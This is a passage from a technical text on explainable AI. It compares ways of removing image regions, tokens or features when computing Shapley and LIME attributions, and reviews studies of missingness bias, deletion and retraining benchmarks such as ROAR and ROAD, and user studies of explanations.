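Suppose each photograph in a collection has a central region that may contain a boat and surroundings that may be water. A boat appears in 6% of the photographs, water in 9%, and both in 5.4%. So 90% of the boats are on water (0.054/0.06), and 60% of the photographs with water also have a boat (0.054/0.09).

A perfect boat detector returns 1 for a photograph of a boat on water. Marginal removal replaces the boat with the central region of a random photograph. Only 6% of these regions contain a boat, so the average output falls to 0.06, a drop of 0.94. Conditional removal draws the region from photographs with water, and 60% of those regions contain another boat. The average output then falls only to 0.6, a drop of 0.4.

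An image editor told to delete the boat always leaves open water, so the output drops by 1, to 0. The edit rules out a boat, while conditional sampling treats the region's content as unknown. The 40% of conditional samples without a boat give the same drop as the edit, and the other 60% give no drop, so the average is 0.4. The edit also depends on what we erased, because the instruction names it. It therefore fails the invariance test for removal rules, much like LIME's rule for tables. The edit is still better for testing whether the detector would report a boat if there were none.

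A second model uses only the water and returns 1 if there is any. Its Shapley values for the same photograph are below.

| Model | Removal | v(∅) | v({boat}) | v({water}) | Score of boat region | Score of water region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat detector | Marginal | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Boat detector | Conditional | 0.06 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Sees only water | Marginal | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
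| Sees only water | Conditional | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.505 |

Conditional removal gives the boat region a credit of 0.405, even though the second model doesn't use that region. Erasing only the boat doesn't change the model's output under either rule, because the water is still there. The credit comes from erasing the water as well. If we keep the boat and repaint its surroundings, we get water 90% of the time instead of 9%, and half of that difference is 0.405. In general, conditional removal can credit a region the model doesn't use only if the summary also erases other regions.

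### How black patches mislead a ResNet

Unlike a perfect detector, real classifiers sometimes mistake the pixels that fill the removed region for something else. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term *missingness bias* for the distortion that the fill itself adds to the output, beyond any effect of losing the original content.

They mainly compared two classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a complete grid of pixels. ViT-S, with 22 million, is a vision transformer. It turns each 16 × 16 pixel patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers can combine any number of tokens, so we can remove a patch by leaving out its token, without replacing the pixels.

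Jain and colleagues trained both models on complete images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on 10,000 other images. They removed patches one after another, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. They did this in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient, using the same saliency map for both models.

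With half of the patches black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't be the main reason. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were barely related in meaning to the original ones. When the transformer's prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. In one example, the ResNet classified a flatworm as a crossword or a jigsaw puzzle, while the transformer kept "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

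Using the average colour, a random colour for each image or random colours for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over. The bias also appeared with other convolutional networks and with irregular regions instead of squares. It was weaker for very large patches.

The main comparison changes both the model and the way of erasing patches. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. The transformer still did much better than the ResNet, so a good part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Dropping tokens instead improved its performance further.

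In another test, they erased people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still predicted the same other objects. The transformer was more consistent. But consistency is the right standard only if the model doesn't use people to recognise other things. If a model uses the presence of a player to recognise a tennis racket, its confidence in the racket should fall when the player is erased.

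"Crossword puzzle" is a correct finding about how a ResNet responds to black squares, but it isn't the output without those patches.

### What the bias does to LIME

LIME calculates its scores from the model's outputs for images with erased regions, so any bias in those outputs affects the scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each image and eight fill colours, then compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are accurate.

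They also erased the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. The ResNet's own explanations did no better on it than random rankings or the transformer's explanations, because black squares changed its predictions wherever they fell. On the transformer, its own explanations did best, followed by those of an identical transformer trained from a different random start.

Retraining with half of the patches missing largely fixed the ResNet's problem with missing patches, and its LIME explanations then did better than random ones. But the retrained network is not the one we wanted to explain. The transformer behaved much the same before and after retraining, so Jain and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need retraining.

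### Is dropping tokens conditional removal?

Dropping tokens meets the definition of a subset extension, but training on complete images doesn't determine what the model does with fewer tokens.

A tiny transformer for the boat photographs could have one token for the central region and one for the surroundings. It would give each token a score and return the average for the tokens it receives. Here are two ways to set the scores.

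| | Boat region with a boat | Boat region without one | Surroundings | Both tokens, boat present | Both tokens, no boat | Boat's token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Version B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions detect boats perfectly, so they give the same output on every complete photograph. If we drop the boat's token, A returns 0 and B returns 1, while conditional removal gives 0.6 for both if the surroundings are water. Dropping tokens avoids the problem of an unsuitable colour, but without suitable training, the model's output may not be close to the conditional value.

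Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, take the opposite view. They describe dropping a token as true feature absence and say that the altered input stays within the model's natural input space. They drop one token at a time from a transformer with 196 tokens, record how much the confidence in the correct class falls, and compare the effects inside and outside a box around the object. If the tokens outside matter more, they suspect that the model relies on something incidental, such as a watermark. The architecture does accept 195 tokens, but that doesn't mean the model has learned to process an image with one missing. This may matter little for their purpose, since they remove only half a per cent of the image at a time.

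### Training a transformer with missing patches

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, treat a partial input to an ordinary vision transformer as off-manifold. They hide a patch by *attention masking*, which gives its token zero weight in every attention layer so that it can't affect the other tokens. They then fine-tune a copy of the classifier to handle images with hidden patches.

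For each training image, they draw the number of patches to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choose the patches at random. If f(x) is the original prediction on the whole image and g(x_S) the copy's prediction from the kept patches, training minimises the average of

D_KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The copy is a surrogate, and the best possible one returns E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], for the same reason as under squared error. After this training, masking patches does approximate conditional removal.

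Covert, Kim and Lee tested seven ways of hiding patches on everyday photographs, X-rays of bones and joints, and pictures of pets. They hid random patches and measured how far the predictions moved from those on the full image. Most methods did well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the methods without fine-tuning, such as attention masking and replacing patches with zeros or with patches from other images, got steadily worse. The fine-tuned models did best throughout.

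Fine-tuning with zeros in place of the missing patches worked about as well as fine-tuning with attention masking, so the training mattered more than the method of hiding patches. Like the earlier comparison on census data, this test measures only how closely each method matches conditional removal.

Jain and colleagues, who concluded that transformers don't need retraining, mainly checked whether the most likely class changed, whereas Covert, Kim and Lee compared all the probabilities, so their results don't necessarily conflict. If the conditional probability of a boat is 0.6 and a transformer returns 0.99, its top class is correct but any Shapley value computed from that number is wrong. An untuned transformer may therefore be accurate enough to show whether removing patches changes the most likely class, but not to divide a probability among 196 patches.

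They also trained a second transformer to output the Shapley values of all 196 patches in one pass. It was about as accurate as running KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations of the model. That accuracy is measured against the fine-tuned copy, so errors in the copy carry over into the scores.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

Convolutional networks can't drop patches, but Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to make them nearly ignore a region without retraining. Their *layer masking* passes a map of the erased area through the network along with the image. At each layer with small filters:

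1. It sets the erased area to zero and fills a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring kept values.
2. It applies the layer as usual.
3. It updates the map, so that an output position counts as kept if any of its inputs was kept.

Near the end of the network, where it would normally average over all positions, layer masking averages over only the kept ones. The strip between the image and the zeros matters because a sudden jump from one to the other activates filters that detect edges.

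The table shows results for ResNet-50 when they erased 16 × 16 patches. The accuracy figures are averages over all amounts of erased area.

| | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random patches first | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Accuracy, most salient patches first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Match between LIME scores and the object's outline | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.250 |

When erased patches were filled with black, erasing random patches hurt accuracy more than erasing the most salient ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches lie next to each other and merge into one dark area, while scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword. With layer masking, erasing the salient patches hurt accuracy more, as one would expect.

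The last row gives the cosine similarity between LIME scores and outlines of the object, averaged over 512 images. A better match isn't necessarily a better explanation, because the network may rely on the background.

An erased area's shape can also reveal its content. If we black out a pair of sunglasses along their outline, the silhouette still looks like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this effect by comparing the network's accuracy under a mask shaped like the object with its accuracy after they cut the mask into four and swapped the pieces between opposite corners. Of the methods they compared, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, which suggests that the network relied on the silhouette least under this method. Black fill also misled the network, which often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

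A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches handled grey fill much better, but it still used the silhouette for some classes, including sunglasses. Dropping tokens doesn't fully hide the removed region's shape either, because the remaining tokens encode their positions. Covert, Kim and Lee found signs that a retrained transformer learned such spatial information.

Layer masking, like untuned token dropping, isn't conditional removal, because training doesn't determine what the network should output when it averages over fewer positions. Layer masking's higher accuracy does suggest that it comes closer to conditional removal than black or grey fill does, since conditional removal with a good classifier gives the best available guess from the rest of the image.

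### Correcting the output instead

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes a newer method that changes neither the image nor the network. The paper opens with a transformer that detects a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the model's prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. So transformers can show missingness bias too, at least with black fill.

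Their method, MCal, takes the model's raw class scores z for an image with missing parts and replaces them with

R(z) = Wz + b.

They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected scores predict the class the model gave to the complete image. For m classes, the correction has only m² + m parameters, and they prove that the training problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Because the bias grows with the missing area, they recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the image erased.

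Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining or attention masking, and it didn't harm accuracy. For two of the tables, using a tree model's built-in support for missing values led to more bias than filling in averages. They also mention a related 2025 method by Decker, Tresp and Buettner, which corrects the model's confidence on altered inputs rather than its skew towards certain classes.

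MCal is a very small surrogate. With enough flexibility, it would learn how often complete images have each predicted class given the scores z, whereas conditional removal uses the kept patches themselves. If the black patches have removed the evidence of a tumour from the scores, no function of the scores can restore it. MCal can correct a general drift towards "healthy", but it gives the same output for two scans with the same scores.

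Their measure of bias also differs from the distance to conditional removal. They count how often the model predicts each class on complete images and on images with missing parts, then compute the divergence between the two sets of frequencies. If we erase the central region of every photograph in the boat example and use exact conditional removal, the detector returns 0.6 wherever there is water. It therefore predicts "boat" for 9% of the photographs, although only 6% contain one, and the measure indicates bias even though the removal is exact. A model that guessed classes at random with the right frequencies would get a perfect score.

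A single correction for all fractions also changes the outputs on complete images, so the explanation describes the corrected model rather than the original.

### Painting plausible content into the hole

We can also keep the classifier as it is and improve the fill. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) used their version of PredDiff to compare marginal and conditional fills. The method slides a 10 × 10 patch over the image and replaces its content ten times at each position. The marginal version takes the new content from the same place in other images, while the conditional version samples it from a multivariate normal distribution given the rest of a surrounding 14 × 14 square.

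The score of a patch w for class c is

log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w),

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the term on the right uses the average probability over the ten fills. If erasing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the score is 3.2. Each pixel gets the average score of the patches that covered it.

In the examples that Zintgraf and colleagues show, the conditional maps concentrate more on the object. The marginal map for a saxophone highlights pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. They think it gives these pixels too much importance, but the difference follows from the definitions, because to score highly under conditional removal, a patch must both affect the classifier and be hard to predict from its surroundings.

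Analysing one image took 20 minutes with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 70 minutes with the larger VGG. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises this slowness and also objects that a distribution based on nearby pixels ignores the wider context. The surrounding square extends only two pixels beyond the patch on each side, so a patch removed from the middle of a hull is filled with more of the hull's colour. The fill doesn't take into account that boats are common on water.

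*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a much stronger generator, an inpainting network called CA-GAN. Its method, FIDO-CA, looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident when CA-GAN fills in the rest. It learns a probability of keeping each pixel, and these probabilities form the map. Processing one image takes about a minute.

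They ran the same search with several fills on 50,000 ImageNet images. To calculate the *saliency metric*, they cropped the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged it and classified it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it is lower for small boxes that the classifier still recognises. The localisation error is the share of images where the box doesn't match one that people drew around the object. Lower values are better for both measures.

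| Fill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder, a simpler generator | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

CA-GAN gave by far the best score on the saliency metric and the worst localisation. A box covering the central half of every image had a localisation error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reasonably reply that a compact map of the decisive pixels needn't cover the whole object. In another test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels first and counted how many it took to lower the classifier's confidence. FIDO-CA needed the fewest, but CA-GAN also supplied the replacements, which may have given FIDO-CA an advantage. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the maps from the other two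 context-based fills also beat those from the fixed and random ones.

A region kept in the image can preserve the output because the classifier uses it, or because it leads the generator to paint something the classifier uses. If we keep only the water in the boat photograph, for example, the perfect boat detector still returns 0.6, although it doesn't use the water. In one photograph of a fish, FIDO-CA highlights part of the net around it, and Chang and colleagues take this to mean that the net is relevant to the classifier. We would have to look at the fills to find out whether the classifier uses the net or the net affects what the generator paints.

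In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) modified existing methods, including LIME and a sliding patch, to fill removed regions with a generative model. For LIME, they made five heat maps of each image and averaged the similarity over all ten pairs. The maps with generative fills were more consistent in many cases but less so in others. Consistency is a weak test, because a generator that always restored the original image would produce the same empty map every time.

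Their sliding patch shows how a good fill can hide a feature's importance. In a photograph of a nail, the probability of "nail" fell only when the patch covered most of the nail. When part of the nail is still visible, a generator can fill in the rest. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a generator may redraw a dog's snout in the same way.

No generator matches the real distribution exactly, and in the boat example its errors change the measured effect of erasing the boat. If the generator paints a new boat with probability r, the model's score drops by 1 − r on average. Under the true conditional distribution, r = 0.6, so the drop is 0.4. A generator that only extends the surrounding water has r = 0, so the drop is 1, the same as when an editor is told to delete the boat. Two studies that both report "inpainting" could therefore be measuring different effects.

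### When the output is one hidden unit

Researchers also ask what activates a single unit inside a network. All these rules apply if we let f be the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has activation 1 when it detects water and 0 otherwise. For the photograph of a boat on water, the unit's scores are the same as those of the model that uses only water.

Deleting the boat leaves the activation at 1, and marginal removal gives the boat region a Shapley value of 0. Both results correctly show that the boat doesn't affect the unit. Conditional removal gives the boat 0.405, because a boat is good evidence that the unit will be active. A researcher who named the unit after its highest-scoring regions could mistake it for a partial boat detector.

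A unit in an early layer of a convolutional network receives input only from a small window of the image, so pixels outside the window can't affect it. Shapley values computed with marginal removal always give those pixels zero credit, but conditional Shapley values can give them credit if they help predict what is in the window.

Erasing one patch at a time avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose a unit responds to smooth blue sky. A conditional fill replaces a patch of sky with more sky, so the activation hardly changes and the patch gets a score near zero, even though sky is what the unit detects. Marginal removal would usually paste in something else and give the patch a high score.

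Filling a removed region with a fixed value can itself activate a unit. Balasubramanian and Feizi show activations from an early part of ResNet-50 that are high along the top edge of an erased square. For a unit that detects edges, the score would then partly measure its response to the border of the erased region.

Zintgraf and colleagues applied conditional PredDiff to groups of units in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. One group in a middle layer responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. The researchers also compared maps for AlexNet's class scores with maps for the probabilities it computes from those scores. For a photograph of an elephant, the score maps for three kinds of elephant looked alike, but the probability maps differed, mainly at the ears, because raising the probability of one class lowers the others.

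In a vision transformer, each token has its own set of activations. If we drop the boat's token, we also lose the units at that position, so we can measure the effect only on units at the remaining positions.

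## Can benchmarks or user studies show which removal is right?

Researchers often judge an explanation with a *deletion test*. They remove features one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and record the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. In both tests, the score is the area under the curve of recorded outputs. Researchers can run these tests without knowing the correct explanation, but they have to choose what replaces the removed features. Sarpong and Commey warn that both curves depend on that choice.

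### How a test can favour its own rule

In the earlier loan example, the log odds of default were 2x_2 + 3x_3, the features had a correlation of 0.9, and one applicant had x_2 = 0.6 and x_3 = 0.5. For her, x_3 ranked first by marginal score and x_2 ranked first by conditional score. Under either ranking, a deletion test starts at her output of 2.7 and ends at the average of 0, so the results can differ only at the middle step, when one feature has been deleted.

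| Removal rule in the test | Output after removing x_3 first | Output after removing x_2 first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.2 | 1.5 | Marginal |
| Conditional | 2.82 | 2.4 | Conditional |

Each ranking scores best on the test that removes features by its own rule. Conditional removal of x_3 even raises the output, because x_2 = 0.6 predicts an x_3 of 0.54, slightly above her actual value.

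With two features this always happens, apart from ties. The Shapley formula gives

φ_1 − φ_2 = v({1}) − v({2}).

Deleting feature 1 first leaves v({2}), and deleting feature 2 first leaves v({1}). Removing the feature with the higher Shapley value therefore leaves the lower output, as long as the Shapley values and the test use the same v. The same argument applies to insertion. With more than two features, using the same removal rule for the explanation and the test doesn't guarantee the best test result, but it can still help, as it did when Covert and colleagues scored explanations of handwritten digits.

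### Rankings that change with the fill

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found contradictory rankings when they compared three explanation methods on image classifiers. Saliency uses the gradient of the output, integrated gradients adds up gradients between a reference image and the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network. They filled removed regions either from a random training image, which is marginal removal, or with a diffusion model, which approximates conditional removal. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the least influential regions first, in which case the output should stay high.

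| Fill | Removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most influential | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Random training image | Least influential | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

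Changing either the fill or the order moves integrated gradients from one end of the ranking to the other. A researcher could promote any of these methods except saliency by choosing a test where that method ranks first.

One of two remedies Blücher and colleagues propose is a reliability score for fills, called R-OMS. It measures the model's average confidence in its original class as random regions are removed. The choice of fill affected this score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions and 0.055 for the model. The model still mattered, since one ResNet-50 lost confidence quickly when average-coloured patches covered the image, while another, trained with heavier image alterations, had learned to ignore them.

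R-OMS groups the fills that produce similar rankings, but it can't show which group is right. A fill that left the image unchanged would get a perfect score. In the boat example, conditional removal of the boat leaves the detector's output at 0.6 and marginal removal leaves it at 0.06, so conditional removal scores better by design.

The other remedy, *symmetric relevance gain*, is the gap between two curves, one for removing the least influential regions first and one for removing the most influential first. A random order and its reverse have the same average curve, so a random ranking scores zero on average under any fill. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 removal strategies. But the gap can still depend on the removal rule. For the loan applicant, the marginal ranking scores higher under marginal removal (1.5 against 1.2), and the conditional ranking scores higher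 under conditional removal (2.82 against 2.4).

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried more explanation methods and more fills and found that symmetric relevance gain did not fully remove the inconsistency. In their main experiment, they ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill.

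They also prove that the problem arises in linear models. If the test sets features to zero, the best methods include occlusion and integrated gradients. If it adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best are saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Zeroing a feature changes a linear model's output by the coefficient times the feature's value, whereas adding noise changes it by the coefficient times the noise, regardless of the feature's value. But the noisy value still depends on the original, so adding noise fails the invariance condition for a removal rule.

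Insertion rankings were more stable because the test begins with an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of its score came from images unlike anything the network had learned to classify. This also makes the rankings less trustworthy. Picard and colleagues think methods score well on the test if they quickly turn such an image back into a recognisable one. None of the existing fills they tried both removed the content and kept the image familiar to the network. They therefore still used baseline removal, but designed a fill for each network by generating an image that produces almost no activation in its second-to-last layer.

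### Retraining after removal

A sharp fall in a deletion test could mean that the ranking found the important pixels, or only that the fill confused the network. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) try to separate these explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with ROAR (remove and retrain). She is not the Hooker who wrote with Mentch.

One benchmark ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the less accurate the new networks should be. The benchmark covered 18 explanation methods on three image collections, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time.

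With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Retraining raised accuracy to 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Three basic methods, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

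But a retrained network can use any information that remains, including information the original ignored. Suppose the clinic's two tests always agree and the model uses only the first. An explanation that names the first test is correct about the model, but if we remove that test and retrain, the new model uses the second and loses no accuracy. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of the key features in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that redundant features can hide a loss of information. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model.

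Their demonstration on artificial data shows how the two questions can come apart. Each case has 16 features, of which only four contain the signal z:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

Here η is a disturbance shared by all the features, ε is separate noise in each, and a is zero for the other twelve features. Hooker and colleagues deliberately rank those twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly as they are removed. With retraining, it doesn't fall until the test starts removing the four signal features, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR reveals that the ranking is bad.

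That is right about where the signal is, but the original model probably uses the other twelve features too. The disturbance is about ten times stronger than the signal, and the best linear predictor cancels it by giving weight to features that contain only the disturbance. Removing those features brings the disturbance back and lowers accuracy, so the test without retraining correctly detects that this model depends on them.

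### When the mask gives away the answer

ROAR resembles training a separate model for each set of features, which approximates conditional removal if the choice of features doesn't depend on the input. ROAR breaks this condition because the explanation chooses different pixels for each image. The shape of the removed area can then reveal the class, much as the selector networks in L2X and INVASE can leak it.

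Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. A network retrained on these altered images can still classify them by the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

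They write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the filled image, and split the information the retrained network can use into three parts:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first part is what the image tells us about the class once we know the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would still tell us about the class once we have seen the filled image. If the fill makes the mask obvious, the third part is zero and nothing offsets the second.

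On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained only on the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on complete images. Rong and colleagues hide the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adding a little noise. When neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels together.

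They compared rankings of eight explanation methods using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
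| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues drop retraining because it hardly changed the rankings with the new fill. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), scored an explanation method in about 33 seconds, while ROAR took 65 minutes to score the same one.

ROAD makes the test more consistent and needs less computation, but its fill is itself a removal rule, which roughly approximates conditional removal using only nearby pixels. The greater consistency doesn't show that this is the right rule. The fill also depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD as applicable only to images.

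An explanation's score can also improve without the explanation gaining any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished explanations without consulting the model or the data, and this often improved the ROAR score. They trace the improvement to ROAR's tendency to score blurry masks higher, and find the same pattern in ROAD. A likely reason is that a blurry mask removes whole regions, while scattered missing pixels are easy to reconstruct from their surroundings.

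### Inputs the model never learned to read

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the case for ROAR. They argue that if a given trained model's confidence falls when its input features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. They object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.

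Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we remove a word by substituting a special blank token. Every explanation then compares the model's output for the word with its output for the blank, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Explanations of two equally accurate models could differ only because the models' outputs for the blank differ.

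Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from texts at random and compared five ways of doing so. Accuracy held up best when they stopped the classifier from attending to the removed words or replaced them with the blank token. The method closest to conditional removal, sampling plausible replacements from a language model and averaging the classifier's outputs, was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. With a well-trained classifier, exact conditional averages should give close to the best possible accuracy from the remaining words, so the result suggests that the approximation was poor and is only weak evidence against conditional removal as a definition.

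They then trained classifiers on two versions of each text, one complete and one with most of its words removed. Average accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points, while accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

The new training also changed which explanations looked best. One metric, *sufficiency*, is the fall in confidence when only the top-ranked words remain, so lower is better. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored 20.0 with ordinary training, worse than Anchors (11.9) and a gradient-based search (17.6). With the new training, LIME scored 27.1, better than Anchors (31.0) and the gradient-based search (34.0). Since the new training also changed the classifiers, these results don't show which ranking of methods was right for the original classifiers.

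Hase and colleagues devised the method that scored best overall, which searches for the set of words with the best test score. Even trying random sets of words and keeping the best-scoring one beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency. These methods use the test to build the explanation, so their high scores are not independent evidence that the explanations are good.

Artificial images can be generated without a given part, so there is no gap to fill. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) generates pictures of birds from which individual parts can be removed. This shows what the model does when a part is known to be absent.

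### Asking people to use the explanations

A user study can avoid the circularity, because people's decisions can be right or wrong regardless of which removal rule produced the scores. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares zero, average, uniform, marginal and conditional removal. It gives a practical reason to consider users, arguing that filling in values hides what the person is being compared with and so makes the scores hard to act on.

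Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight kinds of Shapley value on 37 people, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but nearly half the group rated their own knowledge of machine learning as high. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Reviewers saw a model's risk score and the applicant's or patient's data. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. They didn't know which kind of Shapley value they were seeing.

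The table gives odds ratios with standard errors. The baseline is the average explanation for clarity, and no explanation for confidence and accuracy. A ratio above 1 means that a better rating or a correct decision is more likely than at the baseline.

| Removal rule | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |
| Conditional | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.19 |
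| Product of marginals | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.23 |
| Baseline of zero | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 1.04 ± 0.20 |

People found product-of-marginals explanations significantly clearer than average, and conditional removal significantly raised their confidence. No removal rule reliably improved accuracy, and people didn't make clearly worse decisions with explanations they found confusing than with clear ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, in which people rely too much on a machine's advice. Higher confidence without better accuracy is a reason to worry about this, but a study would have to check whether explanations made reviewers follow wrong scores more often to show that it happened.

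They also suggest that product of marginals may be clearer because explanations that are true to the model are easier to understand. The other results don't support this, because marginal removal is also true to the model and scored slightly below conditional removal on clarity. The standard errors are too large to rank the three rules confidently.

The study also does not rule out that the choice of rule affects decisions. For conditional removal, the 95% interval for the odds ratio for accuracy, compared with no explanation, is about 0.68 to 1.44. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to an accuracy between 67% and 81% with one.

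Errors in computing the scores also affect the comparison between the two definitions. To produce scores quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The predicted top feature matched the one from a slower calculation 80% of the time for marginal removal but only 63% for conditional removal. Reviewers who saw conditional explanations were therefore more likely to see the wrong feature at the top than those who saw marginal ones.

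The same audit included deletion and insertion tests. The zero baseline scored best on deletion at 0.11 (lower is better), while marginal removal, conditional removal and product of marginals all scored 0.16. But people found the zero baseline the most confusing of the eight. Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

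### Matching the test to the question

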